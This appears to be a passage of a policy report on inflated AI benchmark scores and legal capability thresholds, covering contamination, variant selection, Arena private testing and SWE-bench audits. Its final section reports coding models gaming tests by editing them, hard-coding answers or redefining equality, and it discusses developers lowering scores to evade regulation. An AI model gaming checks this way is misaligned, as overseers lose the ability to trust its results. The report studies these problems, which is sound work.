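Some changes exploit features of the test. For example, if every flaw in the benchmark is a memory error, telling the model to look for memory errors saves it much of the searching it would have to do in a real attack. Other changes add something that would also be available outside the test. Extra attempts can be hard to classify. If a model has a 55 per cent chance of finding each flaw and the harness allows two independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.45², or about 80 per cent. The real gain would be smaller,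 because a model that fails once on a hard program will often fail again. The higher figure is realistic for an attacker who can see whether a break-in worked and try again, but misleading for a task in which the first failure sets off an alarm.

The format of the questions can change how models compare. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested older and newer models on two benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. The newer models had no significant lead when each model was scored on the answer it gave the highest probability as a continuation of the question, but they were well ahead when the same questions were presented with a list of four options. Both formats are valid, so a law that named the benchmark without naming the format would let whoever ran the test affect the result by choosing the format.

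### Cheating, carelessness and normal practice

Few people would defend a developer that deliberately trained on the answers, or that hid 19 bad results from a regulator that had asked for all of them. A developer that collects billions of web pages without checking them for test questions is careless, even if it doesn't intend to cheat. Training a model on similar questions is neither cheating nor careless. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues write that training on the test task "is not a malpractice", and they regard it as acceptable or at least unavoidable. Developers want their models to answer questions well, so it is natural to train them on questions and answers.

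The same act can also be legitimate or not, depending on what the developer claims. Choosing the best of 20 variants is sensible engineering, but reporting the winner's score as an unbiased measurement is a very common mistake. It becomes dishonest if the company knows that the figure is inflated and uses it to persuade a regulator. Similarly, a company that looks hard for the best instructions to use in a harness may be doing what good elicitation requires, provided that it measures the final result on questions it did not use in the search.

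The size of the error does not depend on anyone's motives. In the running example, deliberate contamination and innocent selection both raise a 55 per cent model's score to about 62 per cent. Penalties for cheating would therefore remove only part of the problem. A regulator would also need procedures that work when everyone is honest, such as a record of every attempt and a fresh set of questions for the final measurement.

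### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

These pressures exist even without legislation, because customers and investors also look at test scores. A law adds to them for reasons social scientists described in the 1970s.

*Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a reprint of a 1975 paper, examines Britain's troubled experience with a new approach to monetary policy introduced in 1971. Charles Goodhart was an economist who advised the Bank of England, and the Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the original conference paper, credits it with the first reference to Goodhart's law. The law originally stated that an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for the purpose of control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes this version.

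*Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned blog post that appears to reproduce Goodhart's own later account, explains what he meant. Central banks wanted to control inflation, so they set targets for measures of the money supply that had moved closely with incomes in the past. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. The post calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, so it is better read as a warning than as a proven rule.

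The original version of Goodhart's law is more useful here than the popular one about measures and targets, because it concerns a relationship observed under earlier conditions. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart’s Law?*, stresses that the relationship may have been genuine but depended on the institutions of the time. Suppose researchers find in 2026 that models scoring above 60 per cent on our test can break into real networks, while models below it usually can't. The developers of those models had no legal reason to care about the test. Once 60 per cent becomes a legal threshold, developers will build different models. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) argues that, for scores in general, systems built to do well on a score no longer resemble the systems on which researchers validated it, so its validity can "wear off".

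*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further becomes useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur. On our test, if every available trick adds only two or three points, a very high score still requires real ability, but if a few tricks can add 40 points, the top models will mostly be the ones that used them.

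Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, argued in the 1970s that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". He added that the indicator will also distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. This became known as Campbell's law. One of his examples came from schools in Texarkana, where contractors taught disadvantaged children and were paid according to the children's gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test until an outside evaluator discovered it. Most people considered this a scandal, but there was still debate about whether it would have been acceptable to use similar questions from other tests. There is a similar debate today about training AI models on the test task.

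Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators when teachers aimed at general competence, but that they lost this value when the score became the purpose of the teaching.

A legal threshold gives a company near it an unusually strong reason to shift its score by a few points, and each of the methods above can do that. On a commercial leaderboard, every point is worth a little. Under our law, an improvement from 30 to 40 per cent changes nothing, but one from 59 to 61 per cent can bring audits, reports and a delayed release.

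Most companies near such a line would want a lower score, and selecting among variants can lower a score just as well as raise it. If 20 independent variants each have a true ability of 65 per cent, the lowest score among them will be about 59 per cent on average, and a company that submitted only that result would escape the law. A company can also train a model to score lower, and it won't be deterred by concern for its reputation if it can publish one result and submit another.

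Under a relative threshold, one company's inflated score also affects the others. If training for the test has added three points to the score of the year-old model that sets the Forum's threshold, every newcomer has to beat a score that is three points too high, and some models that are better than the old one will stay outside the category.

A benchmark named in a statute may stay there for years, giving developers time to train for it, whereas a private leaderboard can replace a test that has stopped working in weeks. The regulator may also not be eager to report that its test has stopped working. According to the account attributed to Goodhart, authorities that set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may overlook manipulation to claim success. Outside AI, Crooks finds Goodhart's law at work in healthcare, financial regulation and, apparently, energy efficiency standards.

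### When practice teaches the ability itself

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that training for a good test builds the ability it measures. Practising for a driving test makes a learner a better driver, and people still trust the licence. Similarly, a model that finds 70 per cent of flaws, up from 55, after practising on thousands of vulnerable programs may have become better at finding flaws.

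ImageNet's history supports this reply. Researchers had tuned their systems against the same test images for almost a decade when another group built a new test set, following the original procedure closely. According to Mania and colleagues, the systems generally scored lower on the new images, but those that had done better on the old test also did better on the new one. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* cites an analysis of more than a hundred machine-learning competitions that found little sign of severe overfitting (fitting to the particular questions in a test). The worst cases that theory allows, such as scoring 60 per cent by combining random answers through voting, seem to be rare in practice.

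This evidence supports a rule based on rank more than one based on a fixed score. If every model loses ten points on new questions, the order stays the same, but a model that scored 65 per cent falls below a 60 per cent threshold. ImageNet had 50,000 test images, so luck and selection mattered far less than on a test of 200. Its competitors also used a common set of training images, whereas developers of language models choose their own training data and rarely disclose it, so one company may have trained its model for a test much more than another.

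Practice can even make a score more accurate. A model might find 69 per cent of the flaws but report its findings in the wrong format a fifth of the time. It would then score 0.69 × 0.80, or about 55 per cent. If a little practice taught it to use the right format, its score would rise to 69 per cent. The higher score is closer to its ability. A regulator who saw only the lower one would have left a dangerous model not covered by the law.

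Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore recommend that testers give every model the same extra training on practice material before the test. They compare this with the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. Equal practice makes comparisons between models fairer. It helps less with judging a model against a fixed threshold, because the tester still has to decide how much practice should count. The tester also needs suitable material and the ability to train each company's model further.

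Whether practice has taught the ability depends on how the practice tasks relate to the test. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks designed with this in mind, has 24 groups, each with five training tasks and five separate test tasks. Each training task contains some of the rules of an imaginary business, and the test tasks combine those rules in new ways. If the training tasks had shown the whole procedure, a model could have passed by reusing a template. If they had been unrelated to the test, a failure to improve would not have shown whether the model could learn.

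The driving-test argument holds when the test covers all the tasks that matter, its questions are new to the model, and no shortcut gives the right answer without the skill. A tester can check this by measuring the model before and after practice on tasks from a different source. Suppose practice raises the score on our test from 55 to 70 per cent. If the model also improves from 55 to 68 per cent on newly discovered flaws in many kinds of software, nearly all of the gain is real. If it improves only to 57 per cent, most of the gain is specific to the test.

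When a test measures a dangerous ability, a real gain in that ability is also a problem. A company that prepares its model to pass a demanding cyber test could make the model better at attacking real computers.

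## What audits and experiments found about inflated scores

A tester who suspects a model's score is inflated can write new questions of the same kind and see whether the model does as well on them. If the model does worse, and people don't find the new questions harder, part of the old score came from familiarity with the test.

### New questions for an old test

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tried this with GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems published by OpenAI in 2021. The researchers, from the data company Scale AI, had people write 2,108 new problems without help from AI. They discarded problems that a second person answered differently, those that failed a quality review, and some whose answers were too large to match the original set. The remaining 1,205 problems became GSM1k.

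The comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally hard. Fourteen people who had not helped to write the new problems solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new ones may have been slightly easier. Another 19 people tried to pick out the one new problem from each group of five problems and succeeded 22 per cent of the time, barely above the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

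Zhang and colleagues tested the models in the first half of 2024 and early that summer. The worst models scored about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on the old ones. Microsoft's Phi models and most Mistral models did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading GPT, Gemini and Claude models did about equally well on both sets. On a test of 1,205 problems, luck can easily move a score of 70 per cent by 2.6 points in either direction, so a 2-point drop in one model means little. An 8-point drop, or a smaller one that recurs throughout a family of models, is much harder to explain by luck.

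Even the models with inflated scores could do arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, about as many as a Llama 2 model with over 25 times as many parameters.

To test whether leaked questions had caused the drops, the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the exact text of the old problems. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has trained on. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger drops, but the relationship was modest (a rank correlation of 0.36). One mathematics model had among the largest drops although it assigned a fairly low probability to the old problems. The Llemma models showed hardly any drop, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that leaks explain only part of the inflation, and suggest that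 some developers had trained on similar problems or picked the version of a model that did best on the benchmark.

The good result for the leading models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had little room to improve on GSM8K. By June 2024 the best models were scoring over 95 per cent, and a model that already solves 95 per cent of the problems gains less than one point if 15 per cent of the answers leak. Leaks on a harder test could have helped the same models much more. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family with no sign of inflation, and the researchers doubt that Mistral took special care with that model alone. They think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones.

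Zhang and colleagues kept the new problems private but promised to publish them by June 2025. Once published, GSM1k can leak as GSM8K did, so a regulator using this method would have to keep paying for new questions.

### Giving every model the same practice

Testing a model on new questions of the same type can't show how much of its score comes from training on that type. A model trained on thousands of school arithmetic problems will do well on both GSM8K and GSM1k. To account for this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model the same training on the type of question being tested, then measured their scores again.

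Researchers compared base language models trained before November 2023 with those trained later, using 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. Around that date, developers' technical reports began to mention practices such as adding exam-style questions to the pre-training data. At equal training compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

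The researchers then trained all 56 models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before testing them on MMLU again, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before testing them on GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant. The older models gained far more from this training, presumably because the newer ones had already had plenty of similar training.

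After the extra training, models with more training compute still did better, and compute predicted MMLU scores even more closely than before, so the training had not simply pushed every model towards the same score. The researchers also ran a controlled experiment on the older models alone, giving one copy of each model some practice and leaving the other unchanged. The practised copies led by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' lead. When both copies received further practice, the lead shrank to 0.6 points.

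Leaked questions probably don't explain the newer models' lead on MMLU. When the researchers stopped listing the four options, the lead fell from about 7 points to less than 1, and it almost vanished on ARC and HellaSwag too. A model that had memorised the answers should have kept some of its advantage.

Practice also changed how model families compared. Before it, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2 models, and Pythia models did no better than random guessing. After equal practice, all three families performed about equally well for the same compute. The apparent progress since November 2023, measured by how much the best scores had risen at each level of compute, shrank to about a sixth of its original size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K.

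The newer models' abilities were real, since a released model that solves 19 more arithmetic problems in every hundred is more useful to someone who wants arithmetic done. The older models' low scores were misleading too, because a little training could raise them a lot. Three passes through the mathematics material add about 0.03 per cent to the training compute of a model pre-trained on 2 trillion tokens. If a dangerous skill behaves in the same way, a regulator who tests an open-weight model only as released could badly underestimate what a criminal could get from it.

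The experiment also showed that, at least on MMLU, the compute at which an ability appears depends heavily on how the developer has prepared the model. Among the older models, scores began to rise above chance at about 1.3×10²² operations of training compute. After practice on 64,000 questions, they began to rise at about 5.6×10²⁰, less than a twentieth of that amount. This matters for interpreting the sudden jumps in ability that supporters of compute thresholds cite.

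All the models in the experiment are now old, and none was a reasoning model like o1. The researchers obtained similar results with 36 chat models and on five benchmarks beyond the original two. But the method requires access to a model's weights, or at least a way to train it further, so outsiders can use it on a closed model only if the company allows it.

### Llama 4 and the private tests on Chatbot Arena

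On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, users ask whatever they like and then choose between two anonymous answers, so there is no fixed list of questions that could leak. A model's rating depends on how often it wins and against which opponents. A lead of 100 points means users prefer the higher-rated model about 64 per cent of the time.

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. In the announcement, reproduced on a software developer's blog (Willison, 2025), Meta's head of generative AI gave a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". This version reached second place, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s new AI model tests raise concerns over fairness and transparency* (2025), but it was not the version developers could use.

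Three days after the release, the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the submitted version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They then added the standard version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April (The Decoder, 2025). The Decoder notes that many models on the leaderboard have almost the same rating, so a large difference in rank can reflect a small difference in rating. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* records that Maverick ranked 15th of the 101 models tracked at its release on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks.

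In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Each score could then be accurate even though no single model had earned them all. New test questions wouldn't have exposed this. A regulator would have to check that the model under test is the one the company will release. LMArena (2025) now restricts its leaderboard to generally available models.

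Singh and colleagues discovered Meta's 27 private variants by collecting about 5,800 of the site's comparisons between January and March 2025. They found ten private variants from Google over the same period, one from the startup Reka and none from universities. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that can interpret images.

The researchers submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's own models to see how much a company could gain by choosing among variants. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other companies' models in between. In a second trial, two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The first gap must be due to luck because the copies were identical, but some of the second may reflect a real difference in quality.

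Arena replied that the ratings of the identical copies were within the normal margin of error and so did not show that the method was unreliable. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can publish the higher of two results benefits from that error.

The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives inconsistent figures, reporting a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected that the simulation relied on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes. An 11-point gain would raise a model's predicted win rate against an equally good rival from 50 per cent to less than 52 per cent.

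The number of votes explains much of the disagreement. The identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points, or a standard error of about 11 if these are the usual 95 per cent margins. The highest-rated of 27 identical copies would then score about 21 points above its true rating on average. Arena's estimate implies a standard error of about 5 points, which takes roughly four or five times as many votes. A gain of 21 points could move a model past several rivals in a crowded part of the table, but would hardly take a poor model to the top.

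Arena also pointed out that people keep voting after a model's release, so the effect fades. If a model enters with 3,000 lucky votes and then receives 3,000 new ones, about half of the bias remains. If a company had tested more than ten variants at once, Arena planned to mark the model's rating as provisional until it included 2,000 new votes. This would have warned readers about Llama 4, though a developer cares most about its rank in launch week. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first public replies did not address testing dozens of variants and publishing only the best score.

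Private tests also give companies the questions users ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30 per cent. Seven per cent of the questions from December 2024 came up again word for word in January 2025.

To test the value of these data, the researchers trained three copies of a small model on mixtures containing 0, 30 and 70 per cent material from the site. They then used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers with those of a Llama model on 500 difficult questions from the site. The copies won 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 per cent of the comparisons, respectively. Their MMLU scores were 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 per cent, so training on the site's material had not made them better at that test.

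Arena objected that the experiment used a fixed set of questions and an AI judge, and did not measure ratings on the live site. The researchers answer that rankings on the 500 questions closely match the site's own, with a correlation of 98.6 per cent. But that correlation was calculated from models that nobody had trained in this way for the comparison, and Goodhart's law gives a reason to doubt that it would hold after such training. The unchanged MMLU scores are also weaker evidence than they seem, since a model can get better at answering users' questions without learning more facts. The experiment shows convincingly that a model can learn what this test rewards, but it did not measure how many places the model would gain on the live leaderboard.

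Singh and colleagues also found that the site had, without announcing it, almost stopped testing 205 of its 243 public models. Meanwhile, the share of users' questions in languages other than English rose from 24 to 44 per cent in under two years. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through a similar change in the questions altered the final order of the others. The Forum's definition compares a new model with models at least a year old, so applying it requires a test that still includes those older models.

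### Leaked answers and faulty tasks in coding tests

An audit can also examine the tasks themselves. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 public Python projects. Each task gives the model a description of a problem and the code from before a programmer fixed it. The model changes the code, and automatic tests that the model cannot see check whether the change works.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting results on a benchmark it had helped create. The company found both leaked answers, which usually raise a score, and faulty tasks, which usually lower it.

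OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent, or about 82 tasks. In one task, the checks required a function named "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the description, so a model that fixed the problem but named its function something else would fail. If all 82 tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, a model that solved everything else would score about 84 per cent, and only a model that had seen or guessed some of the answers could reach a legal threshold of 85 per cent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent.

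Some models had evidently seen answers beforehand. OpenAI became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks, worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, that the company had judged almost impossible. The checks for one of these tasks required a setting in Django, a popular tool for building websites, that the task didn't mention. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of Django had introduced the setting.

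OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 rounds, varying its approach to draw out anything they had memorized. The models were a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Gemini could do this when given only a task's identification number. GPT-5 had the correct answers and might have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check for this and reviewed the strongest examples by hand.

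The audit shows that leaks occurred at three leading companies, but OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks that each model had memorized or an estimate of how much this raised the scores. The 31 tasks can't be used to estimate the effect, because a model may have solved some of them by guessing well. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

In February OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. When it questioned models about that benchmark, it had found fewer and milder leaks than in the older one, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July because of faulty tasks rather than contamination, as it explains in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

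| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, public part |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 500 | 731 |
| Best score OpenAI cites | 80.9% | 80.3% |
| Tasks under close review | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 that an automatic filter flagged |
| Tasks with serious faults | About 82 | 200 by one method, 249 by another |
| Signs of memorised answers | Exact fixes from leading models | Fewer cases, no complete fix |

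The two counts for SWE-bench Pro come from separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final judgement. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30 per cent.

The faults in SWE-bench Pro could raise a score as well as lower it, because some checks were so lenient that an incomplete fix would pass. On the engineers' count, 482 tasks were sound, so a model that solved all of them and no others would score 66 per cent. The best model scored 80 per cent, so it must have passed at least 105 faulty tasks, or at least 56 on the lower count of faulty tasks.

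Lenient checks explain some of these passes, since the engineers named them as the most common fault in about 69 tasks. In other cases, a model may have guessed what the checks required or remembered the code. The reviewers may also have judged some tasks faulty that a good programmer could complete. The audit doesn't separate these explanations, so it's impossible to say whether the 80 per cent score was too high or too low.

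OpenAI uses coding results to help decide whether a model is safe to release, so it needs them to be accurate. But it also sells coding models, and might prefer to drop a benchmark on which its lead is shrinking. Its criticism of the benchmark is easy to check because it published examples, which include failures of its own model and earlier advice. OpenAI had recommended a replacement benchmark after looking mainly for leaks, and five months later a closer look showed that nearly a third of the tasks were broken, so a regulator has reason to check the tasks themselves as well as look for leaks before relying on a benchmark.

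### Tests on which the order of models survived

The best evidence against widespread inflation comes from older kinds of machine learning. Zhang and colleagues modelled their arithmetic study on work that Benjamin Recht and three colleagues published in 2019. Recht's group built the new ImageNet test and a new test for CIFAR-10, another image benchmark. Systems scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images than on the originals, and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images.

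The drops are larger than those on GSM1k, but their pattern doesn't fit the theory that researchers had tuned their systems to the old images. If they had, the systems with the highest scores should have dropped the most. Instead, the order of the systems hardly changed, and an improvement on the old images generally came with an even larger improvement on the new ones. Recht's group concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. In any study that uses fresh questions, a small difference in difficulty can look like inflation, so Zhang and colleagues had good reason to time people on both sets of arithmetic problems.

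Also in 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues studied more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the most accurate system for a given task. Teams can submit many entries and see their scores on one part of the test data. The final ranking depends on another part, which the organisers use only once. If teams had tuned their entries to the visible scores, the two sets of scores would have diverged. In most competitions they agreed closely, even though some teams had submitted many entries.

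This evidence is strong on how repeated attempts affect scores but weak on the effect of leaked test data. The test data for the visible and final scores usually come from the same source, so a leak into the training data can raise both. *BAITBENCH* cites a 2012 study that documented this kind of leakage in winning competition entries. Kaggle teams also share a set of training data, as ImageNet teams did, but developers of language models do not.

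A relative definition can still work if removing inflation lowers scores but keeps models in the same order, whereas a fixed threshold would cover some models by mistake. But a relative definition fails when inflation differs between models. Suppose the best year-old model scores 70 per cent on a public test, including 8 points of inflation, and a new model scores 66 with none. The new model is better by 4 points, yet a rule like the Forum's leaves it out. GSM1k found differences of this size between developers, and Qwen's lead over Llama 2 disappeared when both had equal practice.

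In a broad index like Epoch's, a leak in any single test has less effect because the other tests offset it. The index gives less protection against a developer that has tuned its models for most of them. GPT-5.2 leads Gemini 3 Pro by 0.4 index points, which corresponds to about two percentage points on a benchmark of suitable difficulty, and nobody has shown that inflation in the two companies' scores differs by less than that. A relative definition can therefore still be used to separate the leaders from models far behind them when scores are inflated, but it is no safer than a fixed threshold for two models close together.

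### Size, frequency and direction

No single correction would make reported scores accurate, because inflation on the same arithmetic test ranged from nothing to about 8 points, depending on the model. Practice had a larger effect in mathematics, where it accounted for nearly all of a 19-point lead, but some of this was real skill that a user could benefit from.

No one has a good estimate of how common inflation is, because the studies were narrow. Zhang and colleagues tested one year's well-known models, plus some that ranked high on a public leaderboard and were therefore more likely than most to have inflated scores. OpenAI questioned three models. Singh and colleagues observed one website for three months. Practice for the type of question seems to be normal among newer models, since as a group they behaved like older models that had received it. Leaks of at least a few questions are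 probably normal too for any test built from public material, although the Llemma models show that a few leaked questions needn't change the score.

Nearly all the distortions that came from developers raised scores, while faulty tasks were the main cause of scores that were too low. But every developer in these studies wanted a high score, so the evidence doesn't show how often companies near a legal threshold would aim for a low one, or how far they could lower a score without detection. Giving every model the same relevant training might help expose such companies. If a model's score jumps after a small amount of this training, as the Pythia models' scores did, the regulator learns that the first result was too low, whatever the reason.

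## Why engineers keep some tests out of training

The audits of arithmetic and coding benchmarks looked for inflated scores in finished models. Engineers face this problem earlier, because they use automatic scores to train models as well as to judge them.

In reinforcement learning, engineers want correct answers and sound software, but they usually have to reward something easier to measure, such as whether a program passes certain tests or whether another model predicts that people would like an answer. When the reward rises, the model may be doing better work or exploiting mistakes in the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. Reward hacking does not require an intention to deceive, because the algorithm reinforces whatever scores well.

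*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes a small experiment in which a model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the scorer checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right final digits and wrong earlier ones, so the model could get full reward by copying the hint. After 20 rounds of training, the scorer accepted 99.4 per cent of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. The researchers had deliberately shown the model examples of copying beforehand, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice.

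Separate test prompts did not expose the failure, because the scorer did not check the same digits there either. Someone had to check the whole answer. Moya and colleagues prove a more general version of this point by comparing two cases with the same scorer, one where every answer it accepts is correct and one where some accepted answers are wrong. Because the rewards are identical, training runs in the same way and leaves the same record of answers, rewards and weights. Nobody can use that record to distinguish the cases without separate information about which answers are correct. When the researchers obtained this information for about a quarter of the accepted answers and used it to correct the training, 95.2 per cent of the model's answers were correct.

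### When more optimisation does harm

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of this problem. It studied reward models, which learn from human judgements to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth (the "gold" reward). This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels.

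The researchers then optimised a language model against a proxy in two ways. Reinforcement learning changed the model's weights. Best-of-n sampling left the weights alone: the model wrote n answers to each prompt, and the proxy picked its favourite. In both cases the gold score played no part in the optimisation. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Two formulas fit the gold score:

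best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the original model. The distance d measures how far optimisation has changed the model's answers, and is zero if the model has not changed. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate the divergence, researchers divide the new model's probability for each answer by the original model's, take the logarithm, and average the result over the new model's answers. The constants α and β, which the researchers estimated from the data, represent the benefit of optimisation and the damage that eventually outweighs it.

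For best-of-n sampling, the curve is a parabola that peaks at a distance of d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, choosing the best of 10 answers gives a gain of 0.90. The best of 1,000 gives 1.25, but the best of 60,000 gives only 1.16. The proxy scores the answer chosen from 60,000 higher than the one chosen from 1,000, although it is worse. For reinforcement learning, the gain returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The reinforcement learning formula fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

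Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it predicted the results well up to 60,000. They found that larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the damage. A penalty for moving far from the original model worked like stopping training early.

Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Random errors in the proxy could not explain the fall alone. If some answers get high proxy scores through luck, the gold score should rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it should still rise.

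Later work has found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, though a parabola fits about as well. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the general design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They conclude that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of preference comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the engineers allow. More optimisation therefore stops helping once K passes about log M. To double the useful K, engineers must square the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to a million.

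A better scorer also postpones the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a separate panel of AI judges found that a model trained with a weak AI scorer performed best at step 200, while the weak scorer's rewards rose sharply. A model trained with a stronger scorer kept improving until the end of the run, but the panel still rejected some work that this scorer had credited.

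Exploitation does not always make a model worse. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of small coding models on 250 tasks. One version was rewarded for passing the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing about a hundred stricter tests. The original tests accepted enough wrong programs to inflate the reward by 8.37 points, but when the stricter tests were used to grade both versions on other tasks, their scores differed by only 0.2 points. The models had written the same wrong programs before training, and 400 training steps did not make such mistakes more common. The result may not hold for longer training or for models larger than the study's maximum of 1.5 billion parameters. An engineer who trusted the reward would still have overestimated the model by about eight points.

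### Visible and hidden tests in programming

Programming makes reward hacking easy to study, because a researcher can show the model some tests and hold back others. Suppose an engineer asks for a function that recognises leap years, and the visible tests use 2000, 2023 and 2024. A program that only checks whether the year is 2000 or 2024 passes all three, but it fails a hidden test that uses 2028, another leap year.

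A hidden test can also catch honest mistakes. A program that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year passes the same visible tests but fails on 1900, which was not a leap year. *Countdown-Code* (2026) therefore warns that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is not by itself evidence of reward hacking. The difference matters more to an engineer who has to repair the training than to a regulator who wants to know what a model can do, since both programs are wrong.

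*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models cheat on coding tasks. It alters the tests in two benchmarks, SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, so that they contradict the written instructions. For instance, the instructions might imply that the right answer is 2 while a test requires 3. The researchers told models to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any pass was a cheat. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected answer was wrong, and 54 per cent of those in which two tests contradicted each other. On LiveCodeBench, which has shorter, self-contained problems, it passed only 2.9 per cent of the tasks with one wrong answer. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised a particular test or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true.

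These rates depend heavily on the harness. GPT-5 cheated on 92 per cent of the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks with looser instructions, but on 1 per cent with the strictest. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, giving GPT-5 the option to stop and ask for human help cut its cheating rate from 54 to 9 per cent. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost nothing, but the models also did worse on the ordinary benchmark, presumably because they had lost useful feedback. Engineers therefore have a practical reason to show a model some tests, but they need to keep others hidden to judge the result.

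Newer models still cheat on impossible tasks. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5 per cent of Anthropic's own impossible coding problems, or 20 per cent when the prompt discouraged cheating. Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, cheated on 45 per cent, or 37.5 per cent when discouraged.

On ordinary tasks the rates are lower. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three companies' coding agents 154 hard problems and hid about 30 per cent of each problem's tests, up to ten. On the 145 clearly specified problems, OpenAI's Codex wrote answers to particular tests into its program 0.7 per cent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Code 2.1 per cent, and Google's Gemini CLI never. On the other nine problems, which had tests that rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules, Codex did this four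 times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice.

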